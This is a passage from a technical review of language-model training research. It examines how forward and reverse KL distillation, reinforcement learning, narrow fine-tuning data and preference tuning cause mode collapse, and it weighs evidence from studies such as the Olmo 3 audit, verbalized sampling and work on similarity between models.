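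Spectral editing uses no examples, but it needs the original weights to calculate how the weights changed. If it discards part of that change, it moves the model partway back to the original, so the recovered information may come from the original weights. The same objection applies to the weight edit by Palit and colleagues, although their random edit shows that the direction removed matters. Their natural recovery is stronger evidence of suppression because it used neither the old facts nor the original weights.

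A clean test has to rule out these outside sources. The repair shouldn't use the original model or its weights, and the retraining examples shouldn't help with the test items. The biography experiment meets both conditions, but the second is harder to meet for a skill such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with others. In that case, researchers need to give the same retraining to a comparison model that never had the skill and check whether the tuned model improves faster.

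Luo, Lee and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their grammar. After suppression but before erosion, the model relearned the upper three levels of rules much faster than an untrained network learned them. After erosion, it kept this advantage only for the top level. These results come from a single run, and comparing against an untrained network can overstate how much knowledge survived, because that network lacks every other skill too. For French, they also used a stricter comparison with a model trained only on English.

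A failed repair doesn't prove erasure either. In the grammar experiment, prompts containing deleted rules didn't make the model use those rules again, even while it still represented them correctly. Relearning also slowed before the representations began to erode, because continued training had made the deleted rules less and less probable. The lowest level of rules always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch. To show that an ability is gone, researchers would have to look for it with several kinds of test, including tests of the model's internal representations, and find no trace of it.

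## The training objective as the cause of mode collapse

A model can keep its old abilities and still give nearly the same answer every time. In distillation, the suspected cause is usually reverse KL. A small student often can't reproduce everything its teacher might write, and reverse KL penalises it little for dropping some of the teacher's answers. RL has a similar problem, because maximising the average reward can favour one answer over others that are just as good.

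Reverse KL became popular because it often produces better small students. Forward KL pushes the student to match the teacher across the whole vocabulary, including a long tail of unlikely tokens, and a small student that can't do this gives too much probability to poor tokens. MiniLLM (2023) used reverse KL on text the student generated. Generalised knowledge distillation (Agarwal et al., 2024) lets the developer choose either divergence or a mixture of the two.

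### Why forward KL raises entropy

Zucchet and Linderman proved that a student trained to a forward-KL optimum has higher average entropy than its teacher, and they calculated by how much. Their proof relies on the fact that training can scale all of a model's scores z_j up or down together, which has the same effect as changing the temperature. If the scores grow by a small factor, forward KL changes at this rate:

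Σ student(j)·z_j − Σ teacher(j)·z_j

At an optimum, the average of this quantity over the training text must be zero, or rescaling the scores would lower the loss further. The two sums are therefore equal on average. Since ln student(j) = z_j − ln Z, where Z is the denominator of the softmax, it follows that:

student's entropy = ln Z − Σ student(j)·z_j

−Σ teacher(j)·ln student(j) = ln Z − Σ teacher(j)·z_j

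The right-hand sides are equal on average, so the left-hand sides are too. The second left-hand side is the cross-entropy loss, which always equals the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL. This gives:

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + KL(teacher || student)

In the earlier three-token example, student A gives every token the same score, so rescaling changes nothing and the identity holds, with 0.78 + 0.32 = 1.10 nats. The identity fails for student B, whose entropy is only 0.20, because B isn't at its optimal temperature. Raising the temperature to that optimum would flatten B's probabilities from 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02 to 0.49, 0.255 and 0.255. Its forward KL would fall from 1.24 to 0.27, and its entropy would rise to 0.78 + 0.27 = 1.05.

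SFT is a form of forward-KL distillation, so the identity predicts that a model's average entropy will equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman tested OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that entropy and loss matched closely on the data each model had last trained on, both after pretraining and after SFT. After SFT, they no longer matched on the pretraining data.

Smaller models have higher losses, so under forward KL they should also have higher entropy. Limited capacity should therefore make a student less prone to mode collapse, at least as measured by token entropy. Much of the extra entropy is useless, though, because it comes from tokens the teacher would rarely choose. SFT can still lower a model's entropy if its examples have little variety, which the next section covers.

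### Why reverse KL usually lowers entropy

Reverse KL has two parts that pull in opposite directions:

KL(student || teacher) = −Σ student(j)·ln teacher(j) − student's entropy

The first part is smallest when the student puts all its probability on the teacher's most probable token, and the second is smallest when the student spreads its probability evenly. The first part usually has the stronger effect, but this effect weakens as the teacher's probabilities become more even, because it then matters less which token the student puts its probability on.

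In the three-token example, a small change in the teacher's probability for the poor token changes which student has the lower divergence. When that probability is 0.02, the first part of the divergence is 1.78 for the spread-out student A and 0.78 for the concentrated student B. Subtracting their entropies (1.10 and 0.20) leaves B with the lower divergence. Raising the probability to 0.04 cuts A's first part to 1.56 and hardly changes B's, so A then has the lower divergence.

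Zucchet and Linderman found the same reversal in a toy model with a vocabulary of 64 tokens. A student with one layer of weights had to learn the teacher's next-token probabilities for a varying number of prefixes. With few prefixes, the student could match the teacher, and both divergences gave nearly the same entropy. With more prefixes, reverse KL lowered entropy, until the task became so hard that entropy jumped above the teacher's. Making the teacher's probabilities more even had a similar effect.

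The divergences agree near a match because their gradients become the same. The gradient of reverse KL is:

Σ student(j) · ln( student(j)/teacher(j) ) · ∇ln student(j)

When the two models nearly agree, ln(student/teacher) is approximately 1 − teacher/student. The 1 contributes nothing to the gradient because the student's probabilities add up to 1. The remaining term, −Σ teacher(j)·∇ln student(j), is the gradient of forward KL. The approximation requires close agreement on every token, including rare ones. A low average KL doesn't guarantee this, because large relative errors on low-probability tokens can have little effect on the average.

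Mixing forward and reverse KL doesn't reliably produce intermediate entropy. Early in the toy model's training, entropy fell smoothly as the mixture moved towards reverse KL, but by the end of training it dropped abruptly at one mixing ratio. In a longer run on grade-school mathematics with a 0.6B language model, only pure forward KL raised entropy above its starting level, and a mixture a quarter of the way to reverse KL lowered it.

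### The divergence or the source of the text

Zucchet and Linderman tested whether reverse KL or on-policy text lowers a student's entropy. They distilled Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters into a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems. For each teacher, they used forward KL and reverse KL, each on the teacher's text and on the student's own, for a total of 12 runs.

Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, regardless of the teacher or the source of the text. On-policy text raised entropy, but only by a third to a half as much as the choice of divergence changed it. The low entropy of on-policy distillation therefore came mainly from reverse KL. Reverse KL had raised average entropy in the hardest toy tasks, but it never did so in these experiments.

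The researchers ran each combination only once, and they measured token entropy, not how many different solutions the student could write. The teacher's size made almost no difference, but this is a weak test of the capacity gap because all three teachers had learned from the same larger models and were about equally confident in their answers.

At a sampling temperature of 1, the extra entropy from forward KL lowered students' scores below the starting model's, probably because a long solution gives many chances to draw a bad token. At temperature 0.6, all 12 students scored between 43.0% and 46.3%, above the starting model's 42.9%. Some of the apparent difference in quality between the divergences may therefore be a difference in the best sampling temperature.

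The choice of divergence matters more in self-distillation, because the extra information in the teacher's prompt makes the teacher more certain, and reverse KL makes the student more certain still. The next teacher comes from this student, so the loss of diversity compounds. In a 7B Olmo 3 model trained on chemistry questions, entropy collapsed under reverse KL. It also collapsed under an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL when the teacher used the student's current weights, but not when the teacher used a slow-moving average of those weights.

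### Forward KL where the teacher is uncertain

A developer may not need to use the same divergence for every token. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) distilled an 8B Qwen3 teacher into a 1.7B student with reverse KL on the student's text. They then had both models solve competition problems and counted the tokens with an entropy of at least 1 nat, where a solution can often continue in several reasonable ways. These made up 18.5% of the teacher's tokens but 6.8% of the student's.

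Their remedy keeps reverse KL on every token and adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8 nats, roughly 15% to 20% of tokens. The added term uses only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, to save memory and avoid the long tail of unlikely ones. Averaged over six mathematics tests, pass@8 rose by 1.4 points for the 0.6B student, 2.4 for the 1.7B student and 5.1 for the 4B student. The 4B student trained on harder problems, so the trend may not be due to size. Average accuracy rose by only 1.0 to 1.8 points.

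Jin and colleagues also compared several other objectives. The table averages their results for the 1.7B student over four of the tests.

| Objective on the student's own text | Accuracy of one answer (%) | pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 30.4 | 47.9 |
| Forward KL | 30.0 | 47.3 |
| Reverse KL with a reward for high entropy | 30.2 | 49.4 |
| Reverse KL, plus forward KL at a random 20% of tokens | 29.4 | 46.4 |
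| Reverse KL, plus forward KL at every token | 30.2 | 51.1 |
| Reverse KL, plus forward KL where the teacher is uncertain | 31.7 | 50.7 |

Adding forward KL at every token raised pass@8 about as much as adding it selectively. Choosing the tokens mainly improved accuracy on single answers. Forward KL alone didn't improve pass@8. Entropy can be a misleading measure, since a student can gain entropy by making more kinds of mistake. Rewarding high entropy kept the student's entropy at a similar level to the selective method, but the student matched the teacher less well where the teacher was uncertain. Two of the four tests have only 30 problems each, so differences of a point or so mean little.

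An independent test found a similar benefit from the entropy-aware method. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) distilled mathematics models trained with RL into ordinary models of the same size, at 4B and 8B. The entropy-aware method gave a higher pass@16 than reverse KL on all four tests at both sizes, by an average of 2.4 points. On one competition test, reverse KL raised the 4B student's pass@1 from 22.5% to 51.8%, close to the teacher's 53.5%, but raised its pass@16 only from 56.7% to 65.7%, compared with the teacher's 73.3%. A student can therefore lag behind its teacher in this way even when the two are the same size.

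Yang and colleagues improved results by an average of 4.9 points by intervening at different tokens. They used a form of reverse KL that needs the teacher's probability only for the token the student has drawn. Raising the probability of an already likely token lowers entropy, while raising that of an unlikely token can increase it. They added up the entropy changes during training and found that most of the lost entropy came from tokens on which the student and teacher already nearly agreed. Each update on these tokens changed entropy very little, but there were a huge number of them.

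Their method therefore shrinks any update that would lower entropy, multiplying it by |teacher − student| / (teacher + student). If the student assigns a token probability 0.90 and the teacher assigns it 0.92, the update shrinks to about 1% of its original size. Making an already unlikely token even less likely normally lowers entropy too, so those updates also shrink. But if the student assigns the token 0.05 and the teacher assigns it 0.005, the update keeps 82% of its size, so the method can still correct serious mistakes.

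### Removing the push towards overconfidence

Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, traced overconfidence to one term in the reverse-KL gradient. Let m be the correct next token in the training text, and s_m the student's probability for it. Reverse KL splits into:

KL(student || teacher) = KL for "m or not m" + (1 − s_m) × KL among the other tokens

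The factor (1 − s_m) gives the student a shortcut. It can reduce the second term by learning how the teacher ranks the other tokens, or it can simply raise s_m so that they count for less. The second term's gradient with respect to the score of m is:

−s_m·(1 − s_m) × KL among the other tokens

This gradient is never positive, so training keeps raising the token's score until the student's probabilities for the other tokens also match the teacher's. The flattened version of student B, for example, gives the first good token a probability of 0.49, as the teacher does, and splits the rest evenly between the poor token and the other good one. Forward KL has no gradient on the first token's score, but reverse KL has a gradient of −0.49 × 0.51 × 0.95 = −0.24, so training on reverse KL raises a probability that already matched the teacher's.

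Luong and colleagues replaced (1 − s_m) with a constant (0.5 in their main experiments), so that raising s_m no longer reduces the second term. They tested this change on three student–teacher pairs, with students of 1 to 4 billion parameters. They scored the students with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a 100-point scale. Scores rose from 27.3 to 27.7 for Qwen3, from 26.7 to 27.1 for Llama 3.2, and from 21.1 to 23.1 for OPT, an older model family.

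The corrected loss increased variety only modestly. The share of distinct word pairs was 0.755 with forward KL, 0.600 with reverse KL and 0.622 with the corrected loss, so the correction closed only about a seventh of the gap between reverse and forward KL. By a second measure, based on overlap between answers, forward KL was slightly less varied than reverse KL. The corrected loss also raised entropy by 5% to 29% over reverse KL on three tests of the Qwen3 student. The persistent push is probably a real cause of overconfidence, but removing it leaves most of reverse KL's tendency to concentrate.

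### Repetition under forward KL

Forward KL doesn't always prevent repetitive output. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models*, distilled a 110-million-parameter diffusion language model into a 10.5-million-parameter student. Such a model starts from a sequence of blanks and fills in several at a time, instead of writing from left to right. The student trained with forward KL fell into repetition loops and wrote malformed phrases.

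Training the student on more teacher text made its output worse, as measured by perplexity (how surprising the text is to another language model, where lower is better). Perplexity was lowest with 10 million tokens of teacher text and higher with 30 or 100 million.

Sun and colleagues blame the source of the training text. They trained the student on the teacher's finished text with some words blanked out, but when the student generates, it must continue from its own partly filled sequences. Suppose the teacher's text always contains either "New York" or "Los Angeles". A student that fills both blanks at once may write "New Angeles", a combination it never saw in training. They proved that a student can match its teacher perfectly on every training example and still generate almost entirely wrong text.

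This doesn't contradict the entropy identity, which covers only the average over the training text. A student can be suitably uncertain on that text and still get stuck after it writes something unusual. On-policy training fixed much of the problem. It reduced the small student's perplexity from 32.5 to 25.4 with a divergence that lies between forward and reverse KL, and even reverse KL on the student's own text reached 27.7.

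The result may not carry over to ordinary language models, which write one token at a time and so don't combine words chosen independently. The researchers also found the loops by inspecting sample texts, and did not count them. Still, loops within an answer and sameness between answers may need different remedies. The divergence has more influence on how widely a student spreads its probability, while training on on-policy text teaches it to continue from its own mistakes.

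### Expected reward with several correct answers

RL gives the model no teacher distribution to match. If two answers both earn a reward of 1, the average reward is the same whether the model alternates between them or always gives one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, by Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), argued that maximising reward alone collapses a language model into a degenerate distribution.

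Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how training breaks the tie. For a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, they show that:

rate of change of ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

Here p_i is the probability of answer i, and a_i is its reward minus the average reward.

The probability of a common answer therefore grows relative to that of an equally good rare one. In the earlier example, two correct answers start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.09, and the ratio has grown from 2.5 to 10. The ratio then grows much more slowly, because a_i shrinks as nearly every answer earns the full reward. So collapse to a single answer may take a very long time in this simple model, although Sinha and colleagues describe it as inevitable.

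A second source of bias is that some answers can be reached in more ways than others. In a small grid world, Sinha and colleagues gave two destinations the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. An agent trained with standard RL reached both early in training but ended up going almost exclusively to the first, even with a bonus for high entropy. Similarly, a language model might come to prefer a conclusion because there are more ways to write an argument for it.

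### Why a KL penalty may not restore variety

RL often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. As an earlier section showed, the best possible model under this penalty gives each answer y a probability proportional to old(y) × exp(reward(y)/β), where old(y) is the starting model's probability of y and β is the strength of the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this formula to argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse, since every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability.

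A nonzero probability can still be negligible. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target itself often lacks variety, so training can work perfectly and still produce a uniform model. Two features of the formula make this possible:

- **Equal rewards preserve the old proportions.** If three correct answers had probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.001, the third would still appear only about once in 700 correct answers.
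- **A weak penalty magnifies small differences in reward.** If one answer earns 1.0 and another 0.9, a β of 0.5 multiplies the first answer's advantage by 1.2. A β of 0.02 multiplies it by 148.

Switching to forward KL doesn't reliably reduce mode collapse. In distillation, the teacher is the target, and the choice of divergence affects only how an imperfect student differs from it. In RL, the KL penalty also helps determine the target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reports that with weak penalties and equal rewards, both directions of KL tend to produce concentrated target distributions.

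GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called MARA that changes the target to have several peaks. Changing the reward can do this because adding −β·ln old(y) to the reward of each correct answer would cancel old(y) in the formula, making answers with equal rewards equally likely however rare they had been.

### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues remove the advantage of common answers by dividing each reward by the answer's probability, which they estimate from a group of samples. If 8 of 16 samples give one correct answer, 3 give another and 5 are wrong, each copy of the first answer earns 1/0.5 = 2, each copy of the second earns 1/0.1875 = 5.33, and each wrong sample earns 0. Both correct answers therefore earn the same total reward of 16.

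In the simple model, training now settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its original reward, so two equally good answers get half each. The drawback is that an answer with half the best reward would still appear half as often as the best one.

They tested the method on language models with HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many valid solutions. The table shows the percentage of valid solutions that each trained model found with the same number of samples. FlowRL is an earlier method also designed to match probabilities to rewards.

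| Training | Causal diagrams | 3D structures | Logical rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

All three methods included a KL penalty, so the penalty alone didn't preserve variety in these tests. FlowRL's poor results suggest that choosing a varied target isn't enough either. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes this weakness to FlowRL's use of reverse KL to approach the target. It proposes approximating forward KL over the answers in each sampled group instead. This avoids sampling from the target, but a group can't include a good answer the model never gives.

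Inverse probability scaling depends heavily on how well a small group of samples represents the model. On the causal diagrams, the share of solutions found ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% depending on the group size and the limit on how much a rare answer's reward could grow, with groups of four doing worst.

The method also needs a way to decide when two answers are the same. Diagrams and final numbers are easy to compare, but when a mathematics problem has one correct result, comparing final numbers does not encourage different methods of reaching it. In the grid world, the model kept visiting both destinations but settled on a few of the paths to each. For stories, every sample is normally unique, so all the rewards grow by the same factor and the correction has no effect unless the developer first groups similar stories.

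## Narrow training data as the cause of mode collapse

By the entropy identity in the previous section, SFT should leave a model's next-token distribution with at least as much entropy as that of its training examples. Models' answers still tend to become less varied during SFT, and the simplest explanation is that the examples had little variety. On this view, a model's answers are about as varied as the answers it learned from, whatever the training method, and the remedy is to collect answers from more sources rather than change the loss function.

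### Changing only the variety of the examples

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They used synthetic short stories labeled by topic and persona to build training sets of about 200,000 stories, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. After SFT on each set, a 2.5B model wrote new stories, and another language model labeled their topics. The fewer topics the training set had, the fewer the model wrote about, and the same happened when they varied the number of personas. The training set size and method stayed the same, so the narrower data must have caused the narrower output.

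In Springer's other experiments, models wrote less varied stories when they fitted their fine-tuning data more closely or were trained on more examples of the same kind. Among the released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. Smaller instruction-tuned models may keep more variety because they fit narrow fine-tuning data less closely.

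*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can also be more varied than the text they are supposed to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

### The Olmo 3 audit

Karouzos and colleagues looked for the same effect in real models. The developers of Olmo 3 released a checkpoint after every stage of training, so the researchers could measure how much variety each stage removed. They tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters and all descended from one base model. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values.

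Two model lines, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, preference tuning and RL. Preference tuning trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. A third line, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to RL. The table shows the change in embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

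| Line | Source of SFT answers | SFT | Preference tuning | RL | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | Many sources, including three GPT models | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | n/a | n/a | −7% | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened at SFT, and preference tuning removed little more. Instruct lost less at SFT and more at preference tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by Liu, which found that SFT preserved variety and preference tuning reduced it. The Olmo results suggest that the stage responsible depends on the data.

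But Think and Instruct ended up with almost equal variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determines when and how sharply a model loses variety, not how much it has at the end. Broad SFT data would therefore help most when a developer stops after SFT, as in the simplest kind of distillation.

RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive because these models also improved much less. They solved 50% to 61% of grade-school math problems, while Think solved 93%, and an automated judge rated their stories no higher than the base model's. Variety also depended on the reward. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%. RL without example answers can therefore preserve variety, at least when it changes the model only moderately.

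The audit compares existing models, so it can't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. The SFT data for Think and Instruct also differed in its range of tasks and in whether the answers contained written reasoning. The starting points differed too, since Instruct's SFT began from the Think SFT model. Instruct's 38% loss is therefore the net result of two rounds of training. The first removed 62%, and the second restored some of it. This recovery gives the data explanation some support, but retraining a collapsed model on almost anything new might have a similar effect. Karouzos and colleagues sensibly advise against distilling from only one or two teachers when variety matters, but testing this advice would require training the same model on answers to the same prompts from one, two and many teachers.

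### How much of the lost variety was useful

Some of the lost variety was mistakes, and the share varied by task. When only correct answers are counted, 83% of the loss remained on IFEval, the instruction-following test, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics and 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Most of the narrowing on MBPP therefore came from fewer errors.

Losing correct alternatives hurts systems that use voting, which sample many answers and choose the most common one. Voting works best when the answers are fairly independent. On algebra problems, Think with its reasoning switched off and an RL-Zero model both got about 49% right with one answer. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 points for Think. On questions designed to invite common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's score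 because the most common answer was often the misconception.

### Why wording stayed varied

The collapse was mostly in meaning. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers to 1.8, while the number of distinct word sequences stayed stable or rose. This is probably because a few early choices determine what a story is about, while its wording depends on hundreds of small ones. Training examples that share a plot but differ in phrasing teach a model to repeat the plot and vary the phrasing.

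The word-sequence score probably exaggerates the contrast. In 16 stories without much internal repetition, nearly every sequence of four or five tokens is unique, which alone would bring the average over the five sequence lengths to about 0.4. The base model scored only 0.23 on story prompts, which suggests that it often repeated itself within a story. Some of the apparent gain in varied wording may just come from this repetition stopping.

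### Switching off written reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think gives the same answer every time because it writes out its reasoning first. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model answered immediately. On most tasks, variety stayed about as low as before, while accuracy fell by 18% on grade-school mathematics and 32% on the HumanEval programming problems. They conclude that training had narrowed the model's distribution over the answers themselves, so removing the reasoning couldn't widen it.

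They also write that variety didn't recover on any task, but their detailed results include exceptions. On the three summarisation tasks, variety measured by embedding distance roughly doubled, for example from 0.09 to 0.22 on one set of news articles. The quality of those summaries fell by 48%, so much of the added variety probably came from bad summaries. Variety also rose slightly on stories, from 0.20 to 0.25, with little loss of quality.

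### Contested questions and one-sided output

Some of the largest losses were on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, where Think's embedding distance fell by 78%. Karouzos and colleagues blame distillation from two teachers, which they argue can't represent the range of views these prompts call for. But Instruct's distance also fell by 78%, so the result doesn't show that the two teachers caused the drop.

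It also doesn't show that either model became biased. Suppose someone asks a model 16 times whether zoos should exist. Its answers would have almost no variety if it always argued for closing them, but the same would be true if it always summarized both sides fairly. Conversely, a model could give very varied answers and still never express a particular minority view.

Think's answers on PRISM still contradicted each other more than they implied each other, while Instruct's did not. But the contradiction scores don't show whether Think's answers express a range of opinions or are inconsistent. To detect one-sidedness, researchers would need to label the position each answer takes and compare the proportions with a reference, such as the base model, the teacher or a survey of people.

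### Typical text in preference data

Preference data can make a model's answers less varied even if the data includes many kinds of answer, because annotators may favour the most conventional ones. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias and explain it using psychological findings that people like text that is familiar and easy to process.

They took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct, and tested whether the raters found the more predictable answer more helpful. As a measure of predictability, they used the log-probability that a base model gave to each answer. Their formula for the reward is:

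reward(y) = true quality(y) + α × ln old(y)

If raters had no typicality bias, α would be zero. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Inserting this reward into the formula for the best model under a KL penalty gives:

target(y) ∝ old(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp( true quality(y)/β )

The exponent on old(y) is greater than 1, so training exaggerates existing preferences among equally good answers. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and a 3 to 1 ratio between the probabilities of two equally good jokes becomes 9 to 1. The correction in the previous section has the opposite effect, because it subtracts β·ln old(y) from the reward to make equally good answers equally likely.

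The estimates of α don't show how strong the effect is in practice. Zhang and colleagues measured log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be substituted directly into the exponent. Raters may also have preferred the more predictable of two equally correct answers because it was written more clearly.

Their own results suggest that typicality bias isn't the main cause of collapse, at least in Tulu 3, an open 70B model. On a poetry task, diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after preference tuning. About 71% of the loss therefore happened before the model was trained on any preference data.

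### Elias and the lighthouse

Themes that appear often in a model's stories can be uncommon in its training data, as Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* They collected 20,000 stories from four models, including a 7B Olmo 3 model, using prompts such as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and just over half contained a lighthouse.

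Olmo's training data is public, so it could be searched for the source. The search found 78,958 stories in the data used after pretraining, and only 3,053 of them, about 4%, contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% among the preferred answers used in preference tuning, and 10.9% in the RL data. Preference tuning and RL may therefore have amplified a theme that was rare overall.

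The overall share may also be the wrong comparison. Many of the training stories were fan fiction or adult material, probably written in response to specific requests. A model could learn from these without using them when it gets a vague request for a story. Counting only the answers to similarly vague requests would show whether that part of the data was narrow. Hamilton and Mimno suggest another possibility, that training to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content leaves lighthouse keepers as a safe choice.

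### Recovering variety with a different prompt

Training might narrow a model's default answers without removing the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues tested this with verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks for several answers and a probability for each. They argue that the most likely response to "Tell me a joke" is one stereotypical joke, while the most likely response to a request for five jokes with probabilities resembles the range of jokes in the pretraining data.

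In the Tulu model, this prompt raised diversity after preference tuning from 10.8% to about 30%, or two-thirds of the base model's level. In creative writing across several models, it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as an ordinary request. Some of the gain comes simply from asking for several answers at once, as human ratings of variety on a scale of 1 to 4 show:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
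|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| A list of answers | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| A list with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list gave nearly all the benefit of verbalized sampling. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from verbalized sampling as smaller ones, and their output quality suffered less, so the method may be less useful for a small student model.

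*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar gap between what models can describe and what they do. When asked to choose evenly among several options, the models gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the scores differed by more than 14 nats, which corresponds to odds of over a million to one at temperature 1. Doubling the temperature would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

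Developers usually wrap each request in a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Leaving the template out can also make output more varied. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compared template and plain prompts for five instruction-tuned models on nine tasks. Plain prompts gave more varied output in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B, embedding distance on one story task rose from 0.18 with the template to 0.37 without it.

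Mode collapse probably occurs because every fine-tuning example was formatted as a conversation, so anything resembling a conversation prompts the model to answer as it did in those examples. The special markers weren't the main cause, since replacing them with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", reduced mode collapse only modestly. Without a conversational format, the model behaves more like its base model, but it is less accurate at mathematics and following instructions, which depend on using the same format in training and in use.

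Asking a model for several answers or dropping the chat format can recover a good deal of variety without retraining, though removing the written reasoning did little. This evidence suggests that Karouzos and colleagues are too pessimistic when they conclude that developers can't fix the loss of variety at inference time alone.

### Similarity between models

If developers train on similar data, or on each other's models' output, different models should also resemble each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had more than 70 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media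 page.

These numbers need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2, though they say in a later revision of their paper that this isn't a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The median was 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the similarity between models may therefore come from answering the same question in the same kind of prose.

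Some of the effect survived the stricter comparison. Answers to the same request exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and the river is an ancient human metaphor. Without a set of human answers for comparison, we can't tell whether the models are less varied than people.

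It is also unclear whether shared data is the cause. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources and contamination with other models' text as possible explanations, but they couldn't check because most developers keep their training data private.

### Training with annotations

Collecting more varied answers is expensive, and a developer may want the style of a narrow dataset without its limited range of subjects. Springer and colleagues designed a method for this. They treat writing as two steps, choosing what to write about (z) and then writing it (y). For a prompt x, a model after ordinary SFT follows:

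P(y | x) = Σ_z new(z | x) · new(y | x, z)

Only the second factor needs to change for the model to become a better writer. Their method therefore aims for:

P(y | x) = Σ_z old(z | x) · new(y | x, z)

To separate the two factors, they make z visible as short tags, such as "LOCATION: Baghdad" or "TOPIC: family relationships":

1. During pretraining, tags written by another language model precede each passage, so the model learns to predict a wide range of tags.
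2. During SFT, tags also precede each example answer, but the loss leaves almost all of them out. The model learns to write an answer that fits the tags without learning the narrow range of tags in the new data.
3. In use, the model generates tags and then an answer, and software removes the tags.

The table shows the entropy of story attributes such as genre, location and the main character's name. The last column is the share of the drop in entropy from ordinary SFT that the method avoided.

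| Model size | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Annotation training | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1B | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5B | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The 2.5B model was about equally accurate with either method, scoring 36.4% on grade-school mathematics with annotations and 35.4% without. In the experiment with synthetic stories, the number of topics in the fine-tuning data affected the model's output much less after annotation training than after ordinary SFT, and the number of personas hardly mattered.

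The method depends on the tags at every stage. When the 2.5B model answered without generating tags first, its entropy fell to 7.01, barely above ordinary SFT. Adding tags only during SFT gave the 1B model an entropy of 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method. Most people who distil small students start from an existing model pretrained without tags, so they would get little of the benefit.

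## Does reinforcement learning forget less?

In the comparisons described so far, models trained with RL kept far more of their old abilities than models trained with SFT. Some researchers conclude that RL resists forgetting by nature. Others think the result depends on the choice of tasks or on how well SFT was tuned, and several studies from the second half of 2026 support this second view.

### Which prompts change the model

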